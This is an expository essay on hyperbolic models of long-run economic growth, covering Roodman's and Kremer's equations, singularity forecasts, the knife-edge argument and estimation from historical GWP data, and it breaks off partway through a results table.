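# Whether extreme short-run growth forecasts signal a regime change in growth models

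## Two growth records and what would count as a regime change

Long-run growth models are equations that describe how the world economy has expanded over centuries or millennia. In some of them, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. These models fit the historical estimates well, but when extended into the future, they predict growth rates that no country has ever sustained and then, within a few decades, infinite output.

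David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) fits one such equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The recorded figures mostly lie near the middle of the range the equation predicts. For 2019, though, its central estimate of growth was about 7%, according to Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), while the world economy actually grew by about 3%. A miss of that size could mean that a great acceleration is overdue or that something is wrong with the equation. To distinguish these possibilities, we first need to define some terms.

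### Growth that stays constant and growth that speeds up

Gross world product (GWP) is the world's total economic output in a year, adjusted for inflation. In Roodman's series, which uses 1990 dollars, GWP rose from $71.6 trillion in 2018 to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The growth rate is the increase as a share of the starting level, here 2.9%.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. At 3% a year, an economy doubles about every 23 years, whatever its size. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises over time. An economy that grows 3% a year in one decade, 4% in the next and 5% in the third is growing superexponentially, though its output stays finite at every date.

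Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level of output. That power is the scale exponent, B. If B is zero, the level has no effect and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 24 years, the next three take 12, 6 and 3. The total approaches 48 years, at which point the equation gives an infinite value, called a finite-time singularity. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, at which a doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. Doubling times then shrink more slowly, but the equation still reaches a singularity at a fixed date.

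Davidson uses a less extreme threshold, explosive growth, defined as GWP growth above 30% a year. In a companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson writes that GWP doubles every 20 to 30 years at the recent growth rate of about 3%, and would double every two to three years at 30%.

### The GWP record and the frontier record

Roodman's estimates imply the following average growth rates.

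| Period | GWP growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.035% | 2,000 years |
| 4000 BCE–1 CE | 0.08% | 840 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1100 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1100–1400 | 0.05% | 1,400 years |
| 1400–1500 | 0.37% | 190 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 130 years |
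| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 82 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 15 years |
| 1970–2019 | 3.5% | 20 years |

Growth has risen unevenly. According to Davidson, it first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so a naive extrapolation puts 30% growth only decades away.

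Those dates are uncertain. Roodman's own figures already show growth of 0.31% in the eleventh century, and no long period above 3% until after 1950. The difference matters when extrapolating by eye. If the intervals keep shrinking in proportion, Davidson's dates imply that growth should have reached 30% around 1940, while thresholds at 1000 and 1950 imply that it would do so around 2100. The early figures are also rough. Roodman assumes subsistence income of $400 a person in 10,000 BCE, and borrows error ranges of plus or minus 75% for 1 CE and 25% for 1700. Davidson concedes that true growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

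The other record covers frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the countries with the most advanced technology. Economists watch these countries because poorer ones can grow quickly by adopting existing methods, but only until they catch up. Davidson puts frontier growth at about 2% a year for some 150 years, with the United States as the usual example, and nothing in that record suggests acceleration.

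It is uneven too. The steadiness is most striking in the United States, and even there the Great Depression interrupts it. In France, which Roodman uses as a stand-in for the frontier, output per person grew by about 4% a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 1.3% a year from then until 2019. Whether growth looks steady also depends on the starting date. Davidson finds that growth in the United States, England and France clearly speeds up if the data begin in 1700 or 1800, and looks constant only if they begin around 1900.

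Both records can be accurate, because they measure different things. GWP growth combines growth in population with growth in output per person, and the latter includes catch-up by poorer countries. In 2019 world population rose by 1.1% and output per person by 1.8%, which together make the 2.9%. The two records conflict when forecasters extrapolate them. The frontier record implies growth of 2% or a little more through 2100, and the GWP record implies 30% within decades. On the data alone, Davidson would rely on the frontier record for the near future, since it is recent and of better quality, and give the GWP record more weight at longer horizons. But catch-up growth ends once poorer countries reach the frontier, so GWP growth cannot keep rising for long unless frontier growth rises too.

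### Extreme growth without a regime change

In these models, whether growth speeds up depends on the inputs to production: workers, machines, skills and technology. An input is exogenous if the modeller sets its path from outside the model. Technology is exogenous in Robert Solow's 1950s model, so if it improves by 1% a year regardless of output, output per person also grows by 1% a year in the long run. An input is endogenous if the model explains how it changes. Some endogenous inputs are accumulable, meaning that their quantity rises when output rises. Capital is the standard example. If a society invests a fifth of its output, an extra $100 of output pays for an extra $20 of machines.

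Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), gives an example in which every input can be accumulated. The four inputs, labour, capital, skills and technology, each start at 1 unit, as does output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units to each input, taking each from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36, under the same rules that produced the earlier fourfold rise.

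A hyperbolic model produces ever faster growth with no change in its parameters. Growth of 0.03%, 3% and 30% occurs on different parts of the same curve. When Roodman plots GWP on axes that turn this curve into a straight line, even the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from the line.

A structural break, by contrast, is a change at some date in the parameters of the process that generates a series. If a country grows at 1% a year until 1900 and at 3% afterwards, its growth rate has a structural break in 1900. In a hyperbolic process, the parameter that changes might be the scale exponent, B. If B fell from 0.55 to zero, growth would stay at whatever rate it had reached.

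A regime change is a lasting change in the mechanism of growth. Suppose that for centuries a 10% larger harvest fed 10% more people, and that after some date it fed the same number of people better. Extra output would no longer increase the population, which would break the loop from output to people to new ideas and back to output. Such a change may show in the data as a structural break, but a change in how output is measured can also produce one. The economist Brad De Long, in an alternative GWP series, added an extra quadrupling between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Spread evenly, that adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over the period. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods had also improved before 1800. Applying it only after that date would create a break in the series without any change in how the economy worked.

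What counts as a regime change also depends on the growth law one starts from. Forecasters who extend the frontier record assume a constant growth rate, so for them a jump to 30% would be a regime change. Davidson uses the term in this sense when arguing that their methods are poorly suited to judging the chance of such a jump. Under the hyperbolic law, 30% growth is further along the same curve, and a regime change is needed to explain the steady growth of the past century. Taken at face value, an extreme forecast from a hyperbolic model therefore assumes that no regime change will occur.

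### Four readings of an extreme forecast

The old law may still hold, and growth may now be due to accelerate. Growth has stalled before and then resumed. In Roodman's series, GWP was slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200, but by 1500 it had risen by 44%. Roodman leaves open whether the slower growth of recent decades is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". If it is a pause, the forecast is right about the direction of growth, though its timing may be off by some decades.

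Another possibility is that the law has already changed, and the equation does not reflect this because it uses one set of parameters for all of history. There is a precedent in population forecasting. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve had fit the past well enough, but people in most of the world began having fewer children as they grew richer. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Davidson thinks the shift to smaller families also ended the acceleration of output, and he dates the start of that shift in developed countries to about 1880.

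A harsher judgement is that growth never followed a hyperbolic law, so the model was misspecified throughout. Davidson reports Ben Garfinkel's suggestion that growth may have made a single slow step up between 1500 and 1900. A smooth curve through a low stretch, a rise and a high stretch can look hyperbolic even if the size of the economy never drove its growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson models history as a sequence of exponential phases, each faster than the last. Either view removes the basis for the forecast without ruling out fast growth. Hanson tentatively expected another phase by 2100, with GWP doubling every two weeks or less, and Davidson argues that anyone who accepts past steps needs a reason to exclude another.

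The equation may also hold over the range that history covers, while the economy is close to leaving that range. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, hold that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Growth in the new regime could be faster, if machines take over invention, or slower, if the economy exhausts something it depends on. This is the only reading on which the extreme forecast is itself a sign of a coming regime change, and the forecast doesn't show whether growth will speed up or slow down.

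These readings can be combined. Davidson, for example, thinks the law stopped applying around 1880 and could apply again if AI systems were able to replace human workers.

### Evidence that would separate them

The pattern of forecast errors can help distinguish an overdue acceleration from a law that has already changed. If the law still holds, observed growth should be above the prediction about as often as below it. A long run of shortfalls points to a break, but a fair test has to allow for the tendency of slow periods to follow slow periods anyway (serial correlation). A break is more credible when its date matches an independent change in behaviour, such as a fall in birth rates, than when the date comes from a statistical test alone. Knowing the cause also lets forecasters ask what would have to reverse before growth could accelerate again.

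Testing whether a hyperbolic law ever operated requires older data. A steady rise in the growth rate between 5000 BCE and 1500 would support the law, while a flat rate followed by a single jump would support Garfinkel. The estimates are probably too rough to decide between them. Michael Kremer got around the dating problem by comparing five regions, ranging from Eurasia to Flinders Island, off Tasmania, that had lost contact with one another by about 10,000 years ago. Their ranking by initial population exactly matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500. This would happen by chance only once in 120 times, and it is what one would expect if more people produce more ideas. But Davidson notes that part of the match could have another explanation, because Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

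Past growth figures cannot show where an equation stops working. That requires knowing what the equation leaves out, such as the time inventions take to spread or the supply of energy, and how fast the economy must grow before each omission matters. Roodman suggests that treating growth as a continuous process may be harmless at 1% a year and misleading at 1% an hour. An omission that starts to matter at 5% a year would affect a forecast of 30% a year, but one that matters only at 1% an hour would not.

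Another decade of growth at 3% would weaken the case that an acceleration is overdue, but it would do little to distinguish between the other explanations. A rise to 7% would be hard to interpret, since either a return to the old law or a new mechanism could produce it.

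## Deriving the near-term forecast from the growth equation

Without the random shocks and the depreciation that the full model adds, Roodman's growth equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is GWP, dy/dt is the rate at which it rises, B is the scale exponent and s is a constant that sets the pace. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B, which rises with output whenever B is above zero. The singularity date and the growth rate in every earlier year both follow from this one line.

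### Solving the equation

The equation is awkward to solve directly, because the growth rate keeps changing with y. It becomes easy if one tracks y^(−B) instead. Call this quantity x. As y rises, x falls, and y becomes infinite exactly when x reaches zero. By the chain rule of calculus,

dx/dt = −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt

Substituting s·y^(1+B) for dy/dt cancels every power of y and leaves

dx/dt = −B·s

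So x falls by the same amount every year. Anything that does this from a positive start runs out on a definite date. That date, T, is the singularity. With T − t years still to go, x equals s·B·(T − t), and turning x back into output gives

y = [s·B·(T − t)]^(−1/B)

The growth rate, s·y^B, is s divided by x, so

growth rate = 1 / (B·(T − t))

The constant s and the size of the economy have dropped out, so growth in any year depends only on B and the number of years left until the singularity. With B at 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, growth in 1950 should be 1/(0.55 × 97), or 1.9%.

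| Year | Years left to 2047 | Implied growth per year | Time until output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 197 | 0.9% | 62 years |
| 1900 | 147 | 1.2% | 47 years |
| 1950 | 97 | 1.9% | 31 years |
| 2000 | 47 | 3.9% | 15 years |
| 2020 | 27 | 6.7% | 9 years |
| 2030 | 17 | 10.7% | 5 years |
| 2040 | 7 | 26% | 2 years |

The doubling times account for growth speeding up during each doubling. At this value of B, each doubling takes 32% of the remaining time. The equation's 6.7% growth for 2020 is close to Davidson's central estimate of 7% from the full model, so using the equation alone changes the estimate little. In the equation, growth passes 30% a year in 2041, about six years before output becomes infinite. Davidson gives 2043 as the full model's median for the first year of explosive growth.

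It is tempting to treat the infinity in 2047 as a distant artefact and the near-term growth rate as a more modest, separate forecast. The formula rules this out. Once B is settled, the growth rate fixes the date and the date fixes the growth rate. Suppose we start from the 2.9% growth recorded in 2019 and keep B at 0.55. The years left are then 1/(0.55 × 0.029), or 63, and the singularity moves to 2082. To keep both 2.9% and 2047, B would have to be about 1.2. But then growth in 1900 should have been under 0.6%, when Roodman's series has about 2% for that period. (The original B of 0.55 is already too low there, at 1.2%.)

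The formula also implies that the growth rate rises each year by B times its own square. For an economy growing at 3%, that is an increase of 0.05 percentage points a year, far too little to notice among ordinary booms and recessions. At 6.7%, it is 0.25 points a year. A hyperbolic economy therefore looks almost exponential until fairly close to the date when its growth rate would become infinite.

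### Curves that never reach infinity

If B is zero, growth is exponential, so output eventually passes every level but is finite at every date. Roodman quotes Solow's quip that it is quite another thing to say that a quantity "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". If B is positive, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which moves steadily further away as B approaches zero. For an economy growing at 3%, that date is 61 years away if B is 0.55, about 330 if B is 0.1, and more than 3,000 if B is 0.01.

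Growth rates can also rise without limit and without a singularity, so that output is still finite at every date. The demographer Ronald Lee built a model of this kind in 1988, in which population and technology drive each other. Roodman explains that growth rates in Lee's model depend on the logarithms of population and technology, where the hyperbolic equation has a power. In a version with one variable, the growth rate would be k·ln y, for a constant k. Each doubling of output then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in the hyperbolic case with B at 0.55 each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.46. Under Lee's rule, ln y grows exponentially, so y is the exponential of an exponential, and this is called double-exponential growth.

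Over a limited record, the two curves can be very hard to tell apart. If a double-exponential path matches the table's growth rate in 1850 and 1950, the two growth rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point throughout the years between, and by 1950 the levels of output differ by about 6%. The errors in historical GWP estimates are several times larger than that. The paths separate after 1950.

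| Year | Hyperbolic growth rate | Double-exponential growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 2000 | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| 2040 | 26% | 3.5% |
| 2047 | infinite | 3.7% |

The double-exponential path reaches 30% a year only around 2340. The matching dates are arbitrary, so its 3.1% figure for 2020 is no evidence that Lee's form is correct. But the example shows that a good fit to the past, even over a century, does little to constrain the singularity date, which depends on the assumption that growth responds to a power of output.

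### Why a larger economy might grow faster

A good fit would mean little without a reason for the growth rate to depend on population size. Von Foerster and his colleagues started by observing that exponential growth doesn't require contact between people. If two separate groups each grow at 2%, the two together grow at 2%. But real people compete for land, which slows growth as numbers rise, and copy each other's inventions, which speeds it up.

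Copying matters because ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. As Davidson explains, new factories can all use the existing designs. That is why doubling labour, capital and skills was enough to double output in Roodman's four-input example, and why doubling technology as well quadrupled it. Economists call this more than proportional rise increasing returns to scale. It drives acceleration when every input that has to grow is accumulable.

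Most of these models use a Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to its own power and multiplies the results. Suppose the powers are 1 for technology, 0.3 for capital, 0.6 for labour and 0.1 for land, and land is fixed. Doubling capital and labour multiplies output by 1.87, slightly less than 2 because there is no more land to work. Doubling technology too multiplies output by 3.73. Doubling the accumulable inputs (technology, capital and labour) more than doubles output if their powers add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 1.9.

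In the simplest case, there is one input, K, output is K^a, and society reinvests a fraction s of output. Then K grows by s·K^a a year, which is the growth equation with 1 + B equal to a. Increasing returns (a above 1) give hyperbolic growth, constant returns give exponential growth, and with diminishing returns the growth rate falls toward zero.

### Kremer's model of population and technology

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, arrives at a hyperbolic law from one assumption about food and one about invention.

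Output is A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population, α is between 0 and 1, and land is fixed at one unit. Income per person is therefore A·P^(α−1), which falls as population grows because each person has less land. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income is above a subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. In the simple version this adjustment is immediate, so income stays at subsistence and population is always as large as technology allows. That size is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer's generous estimate for 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land, is about a third. Technology that is 1% better can then support about 3% more people.

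The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of how many people there are. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and everybody can use them all. The growth rate of technology is then r·P, where r is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, the growth rate of population is r·P/(1−α). This rate is proportional to population, which gives the hyperbolic equation for population with B equal to 1.

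Kremer replies that the law applies to everyone who shares a pool of ideas, so large, poor countries with little invention don't refute it. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from at least as many people. Kremer also allows research productivity to rise with income, which could explain why crowded, poor countries like India and China invented relatively little. If land's share of output is a third, extra people would reduce total invention only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. Even then, the law still holds in the model's long run, because population grows in response to better technology and income per person does not fall.

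A more serious worry is that ideas may get harder to find. Charles Jones proposed a research equation in which technology rises each year by r·P·A^φ. Kremer's simple model sets φ to 1, so a given number of people improve technology by a constant percentage. If φ is zero, they add a constant absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology improves. Kremer finds that in this case the population growth rate is still proportional to roughly P^(2/3), so growth still accelerates, but less strongly. In general, the scale exponent in this model is 1 − (1−α)(1−φ), so with land's share at a third, φ would have to fall to −2 before growth stopped accelerating. As long as more output means more people, ideas can become much harder to find without ending hyperbolic growth.

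Kremer and Lee give similar accounts of population and technology, but only Kremer's equations contain a singularity. Kremer describes the functional forms in both models as restrictive assumptions that make the models tractable. The economic argument supports growth that rises with scale, but gives much weaker support for the exact power law that produces an infinity on a particular date.

### Roodman's version with many inputs

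Kremer's simple model keeps income per person fixed, which is reasonable for 1500 but plainly wrong for 1950. Roodman's model lets all the main inputs vary, combining technology, capital, population and skills in a Cobb-Douglas function. The stock of each input grows as society reinvests some output in it and shrinks as part of it wears out or dies. The level of technology makes that reinvestment more or less effective, which can represent ideas getting harder to find, as well as parents having fewer children and educating them more as technology advances.

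There is no general formula for how this system evolves, so Roodman simulates it. Two runs start with population at 1 and differ only in the starting level of the other inputs, which is 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the higher value stays nearly static for a very long time and then explodes around 1800. The other sinks into a poverty trap because depreciation outpaces reinvestment. With depreciation in the equation, increasing returns make the economy unstable, so it can either take off or decline.

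Roodman derives a sufficient condition for this instability. The returns to scale across all accumulable inputs, including technology, must exceed constant returns by enough to outweigh any tendency of better technology to make further reinvestment less productive. With the simulation's parameters, the condition fails only if the number that describes how each advance affects the next is −9 or lower. Roodman recalculates an estimate of this number from US data on research productivity, which has fallen steeply, and gets about −3. (This figure is not comparable with the −2 above, because the input to research here is output, whereas in Jones's equation it is people.) On these assumptions, research productivity has not fallen nearly enough to stabilise the system.

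The many-input model also justifies using a single equation for GWP. Each input affects the others, so if one goes to infinity on some date, the rest must either do the same or collapse then. As the date approaches, depreciation becomes negligible and every exploding input increasingly follows its own version of the one-variable equation. The single scale exponent B therefore represents the combined strength of all the feedbacks. This approximation is best near the singularity and worse for the millennia when population and income per person behaved very differently, which Roodman lists among the model's drawbacks.

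### The knife-edge argument

Steady growth is much harder to derive. If every input can be accumulated, Roodman's model allows constant positive growth only when the terms in the instability condition balance exactly. Solow's model produces steady growth only because Solow assumed it.

Jones made the same complaint about models of endogenous technological change. Paul Romer's 1990 model uses the research equation above with φ equal to 1. If the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(φ−1), which is the hyperbolic law again, with B equal to φ − 1. If φ is above 1, technology reaches infinity in finite time. If φ is below 1, growth declines towards zero. Growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. Economists call this objection the linearity critique because exponential growth requires the equation to be exactly linear in A.

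There is no obvious reason for φ to be 1. Davidson says that researchers use up the easy discoveries first, which lowers φ, while better tools and knowledge help them make new discoveries, which raises it. These effects have unrelated causes, so it would be a coincidence if they cancelled. Models where capital drives growth require a similar coincidence, since doubling the machines per worker has to make each worker exactly twice as productive. Solow remarked that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck".

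According to Davidson, the economist Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models can produce steady exponential growth only under a knife-edge condition. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, shows that a model needs at least one knife-edge assumption to make growth follow any given functional form, exponential or not. That includes hyperbolic growth from an exact power law with the same B for twelve thousand years. The looser prediction that growth speeds up is more robust, because it holds for any B above zero.

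If B is close to zero but not exactly zero, growth changes slowly. With growth now at 2% a year and B at 0.05, the singularity is a thousand years away, and growth will have risen only to 2.2% in a century. If B is −0.05, it will have fallen to 1.8%. The knife-edge argument is therefore strong against exponential growth that lasts forever, but weak against growth that stays roughly exponential for a century or two. It still removes one reason for confidence in extending the frontier record to 2100, because theory does not make steady growth the natural state of an economy. Davidson concludes that the recent steady period is more likely to be a transition than it would otherwise seem.

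### Steady growth from a growing population

Jones's own solution assumes that φ is below 1. Each percentage improvement in technology then needs more research than the last, so growth continues only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number rises by n% a year, technology growth settles at n/(1−φ)% a year. For example, if the number of researchers rises by 1% a year and φ is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year. Any φ below 1 gives steady growth, so φ no longer has to take an exact value.

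These models are called semi-endogenous because they explain technology but take its ultimate source from outside the model. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) point out that in practice this source has to be population, since it is hard to think of another input that can keep growing without anyone producing it. This fits an observation that *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* traces to a 1995 paper by Jones. Populations have grown greatly over the past century and the share of people doing research has grown even faster, which should have raised the economic growth rate if φ were 1, but the rate has not risen.

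The same research equation produces accelerating growth in Kremer's model because output there determines the size of the population. If population instead grows at a steady rate, independently of output, income also grows steadily. One theory of invention can therefore explain both hyperbolic growth in the past and exponential growth today, provided that something broke the link from output to population in between.

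The theory still requires an exact condition, which is now that population grows exponentially. Jones defends this on biological grounds, arguing that people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. But Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed fairly constant. Davidson answers that other changes made up the difference, and cites an estimate by John Fernald and Jones that the rising share of workers in research accounts for 58% of US growth since 1950 and better education for another 20%. This is plausible, but it means that steady growth depended on a series of offsetting changes, which is close to the kind of luck the theory was meant to avoid.

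Those changes also cannot continue indefinitely, since the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. Because population growth is expected to slow too, semi-endogenous models imply that income growth will slow during this century. Davidson cites one projection that income growth will average 0.45% a year to 2100. If population stops growing, the growth rate falls towards zero, though output can still rise forever. Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, use that case to argue that economists should stop treating exponential growth as the only regular kind. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent period of steady growth, and so expects growth to slow unless something such as automation intervenes.

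### Steady growth from new firms

A rival solution lets research have increasing returns but offsets them with another mechanism. In *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018), that mechanism is competition. Firms invest in improving their own products, and if the number of firms were fixed, output would go to infinity. But better technology makes business more profitable, which attracts new firms with new products. They divide the market and spread research more thinly, so each product improves more slowly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that reinvests its revenue in making pizza more productively. Eventually people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and much of what the pizzeria has learned doesn't help it make them.

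Peretto finds steady growth for "a thick set of parameter values", which would answer the knife-edge argument directly. Davidson suspects that the model still depends on an exact condition, because it makes each firm's fixed cost proportional to the firm's level of technology. Peretto confirmed to Davidson that growth would not be exponential if the cost rose with the 0.9 power of technology instead. Proportional costs may be a natural assumption, since otherwise fixed costs might shrink to nothing or take up the whole budget. A related model, *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (2025), likewise relies on the cost of creating a product growing as fast as the profits from one.

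The model also has the odd implication that, if new products hold growth back, a government could make growth explode by banning them. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates the size of this effect for models of the same family: under standard assumptions, permanently cutting the variety of goods to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in the level of consumption. Models can escape this result by assuming severely diminishing returns to research, but the paper argues that this assumption is empirically doubtful and concludes that growing variety is not the main reason larger populations have failed to bring faster growth. Davidson adds that many industries, including search engines and chip production, have become concentrated in a few firms, whereas the theory implies ever more fragmentation.

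The theory has since gained some empirical support. In *Super-robust endogenous growth*, Massari and Peretto (2026) allow returns to firms' knowledge to be increasing, constant or decreasing, and infer which from how a country's growth rate converges on its long-run value. They find increasing returns in a panel of countries since the industrial revolution. Their equation assumes that growth converges on a steady rate, so the result cannot show that entry by new firms keeps growth steady. But it does suggest that increasing returns, the main ingredient of hyperbolic growth, are still present in modern economies.

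## Fitting the equation to long-run historical data

The growth equation cannot give a date until someone estimates its parameters from historical figures. In 1960, von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted it to 24 population estimates dating from the time of Christ to 1958.

Plotting population against the years left until the singularity on logarithmic axes turns a hyperbolic curve into a straight line, but only if the singularity's date is right. The three authors therefore estimated the date along with the line. The best fit was 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Their slope corresponds to a B of about 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%.

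They also asked how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Extended backwards, the curve gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is conceivable. But it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, so it clearly doesn't hold that far back.

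### A forecast that took decades to fail

The date has now passed. World population is about 8.3 billion and grows by less than 1% a year, while the formula gives 179 billion for one year before the singularity. But the forecast looked good for decades. Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, dates the departure from the curve to about 2000. The table compares the 1960 formula with the population figures that Roodman uses.

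| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |

The departure from the hyperbolic curve was visible much sooner in the growth rate, which peaked in 1968 and fell below the curve's rate in the mid-1970s, when population was still 12% above the curve. That surplus took almost twenty years to disappear. A hyperbolic forecast can therefore seem accurate for population size long after its growth rate is wrong.

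The margin of five and a half years was also too narrow, because it assumed that population followed a curve of this form with independent errors around it. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

### Kremer's regression and its errors

Kremer fitted the growth rate of population instead of its level. He regressed the average growth rate between each pair of successive population estimates on the population at the start of the interval. This is an improvement because each prediction starts from the actual population. If a plague leaves the world below the curve, the regression doesn't predict that population will jump back to it.

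Kremer's series runs back to 1 million BCE. Roodman reports that the regression on data up to 1960, before the worldwide fall in fertility, gives a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. (A standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically miss the true value by chance if the model were correct.) Another version of the regression gives 1.03. Both estimates are close to 1, the value in Kremer's simple theory.

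The regression's weakness is that it treats chance as an independent random error added to the growth rate the equation predicts for an interval. But in a hyperbolic process, a shock early in the interval also changes the growth that follows. Suppose B is 1 and a population starts out growing by 1% a year. The equation predicts that after 80 years it will be 5 times its original size. If a shock at the start adds 10% to the population, it will instead be 9.2 times its original size, and if the shock removes 10%, it will be 3.2 times. Applying the same 10% error at the end would give a range of only 4.5 to 5.5.

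So the true range is wider than the regression implies, and it extends further upward than downward. The regression also can't correctly describe growth over both five years and ten, because growth in the second five years depends on the shocks in the first. Kremer's intervals range from a few years to hundreds of thousands of years.

Roodman measured the loss of precision by generating artificial histories with a known B of 0.55 and estimating B from each. Estimates from a Kremer-style regression had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for Roodman's own method. The comparison favours Roodman's method because the histories came from Roodman's model, but it gives a rough idea of the size of the loss.

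### How Roodman's model handles chance

Roodman circulated the model in 2020 and posted the paper to a preprint archive in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019. In the model, GWP changes at every instant in three ways. Reinvestment adds s·y^(1+B), as in the simple equation. Depreciation removes a fixed fraction of output. A random shock moves output up or down, and growth in the next instant starts from the resulting level. Stochastic calculus makes it possible to add up infinitely many such steps, so the same rules apply over a day and over a thousand years.

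To fit the model, Roodman predicts each observation from the one before. Given GWP in 1870, for example, the model produces a probability distribution for GWP in 1913, which shows how likely the recorded figure was. Roodman then chooses the parameters that make the whole sequence of recorded figures most likely. This method, called maximum likelihood estimation, can handle observations that are very unevenly spaced. In this series, the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine.

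All this would normally take a lot of simulation. Roodman avoids most of it by substituting x = y^(−B), as in the derivation above. The substitution turns the model into one that financial economists already use, which has an exact formula for its probabilities.

The formula is convenient, but it works only if the shocks grow with the economy in one particular way. At the preferred estimates, a typical one-year shock is 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE, 1.5% in 1 CE and 10% in 2019. The 2019 figure is far too high, since annual growth in Roodman's own series has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. Roodman concedes that this inflexibility may make the model's estimate of how random economic history has been inaccurate.

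A forecast uses many simulated histories that start at the 2019 level of GWP. The median explosion year is the year by which GWP has become infinite in half of them. Explosion years vary much more among histories that start in 10,000 BCE. Of twenty that Roodman plots, one explodes by 3000 BCE, and some have not exploded by 5000 CE.

### The preferred estimate and its rivals

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. It comes from a fit to data going back to 10,000 BCE, with one figure per decade after 1950. The median explosion year is 2047, and Roodman gives a 95% range for that median of 16 years either way. Davidson gives the model's 80% range for the first year of growth above 30% as 2034 to 2065.

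In Roodman's fitted model, the probability that GWP never explodes, starting from 2019, is below 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that adding chance would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable. The probability is so low because estimated depreciation is only about 0.003% a year. GWP would have to fall to around $70 million before depreciation outweighed reinvestment, and even in 10,000 BCE it was $1.6 billion.

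These ranges allow for random shocks and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. Roodman tests the equation against exponential growth and decisively rejects exponential growth, but only in the form of a single constant growth rate for the whole period, which few people would defend. He does not test the equation against Garfinkel's or Hanson's step changes.

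The results for other data are as follows.

| Series | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| **GWP from 10,000 BCE** | | |
| One figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Preferred, with past figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with past figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's series, stopping in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
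| **GWP from 1 million BCE** | | |
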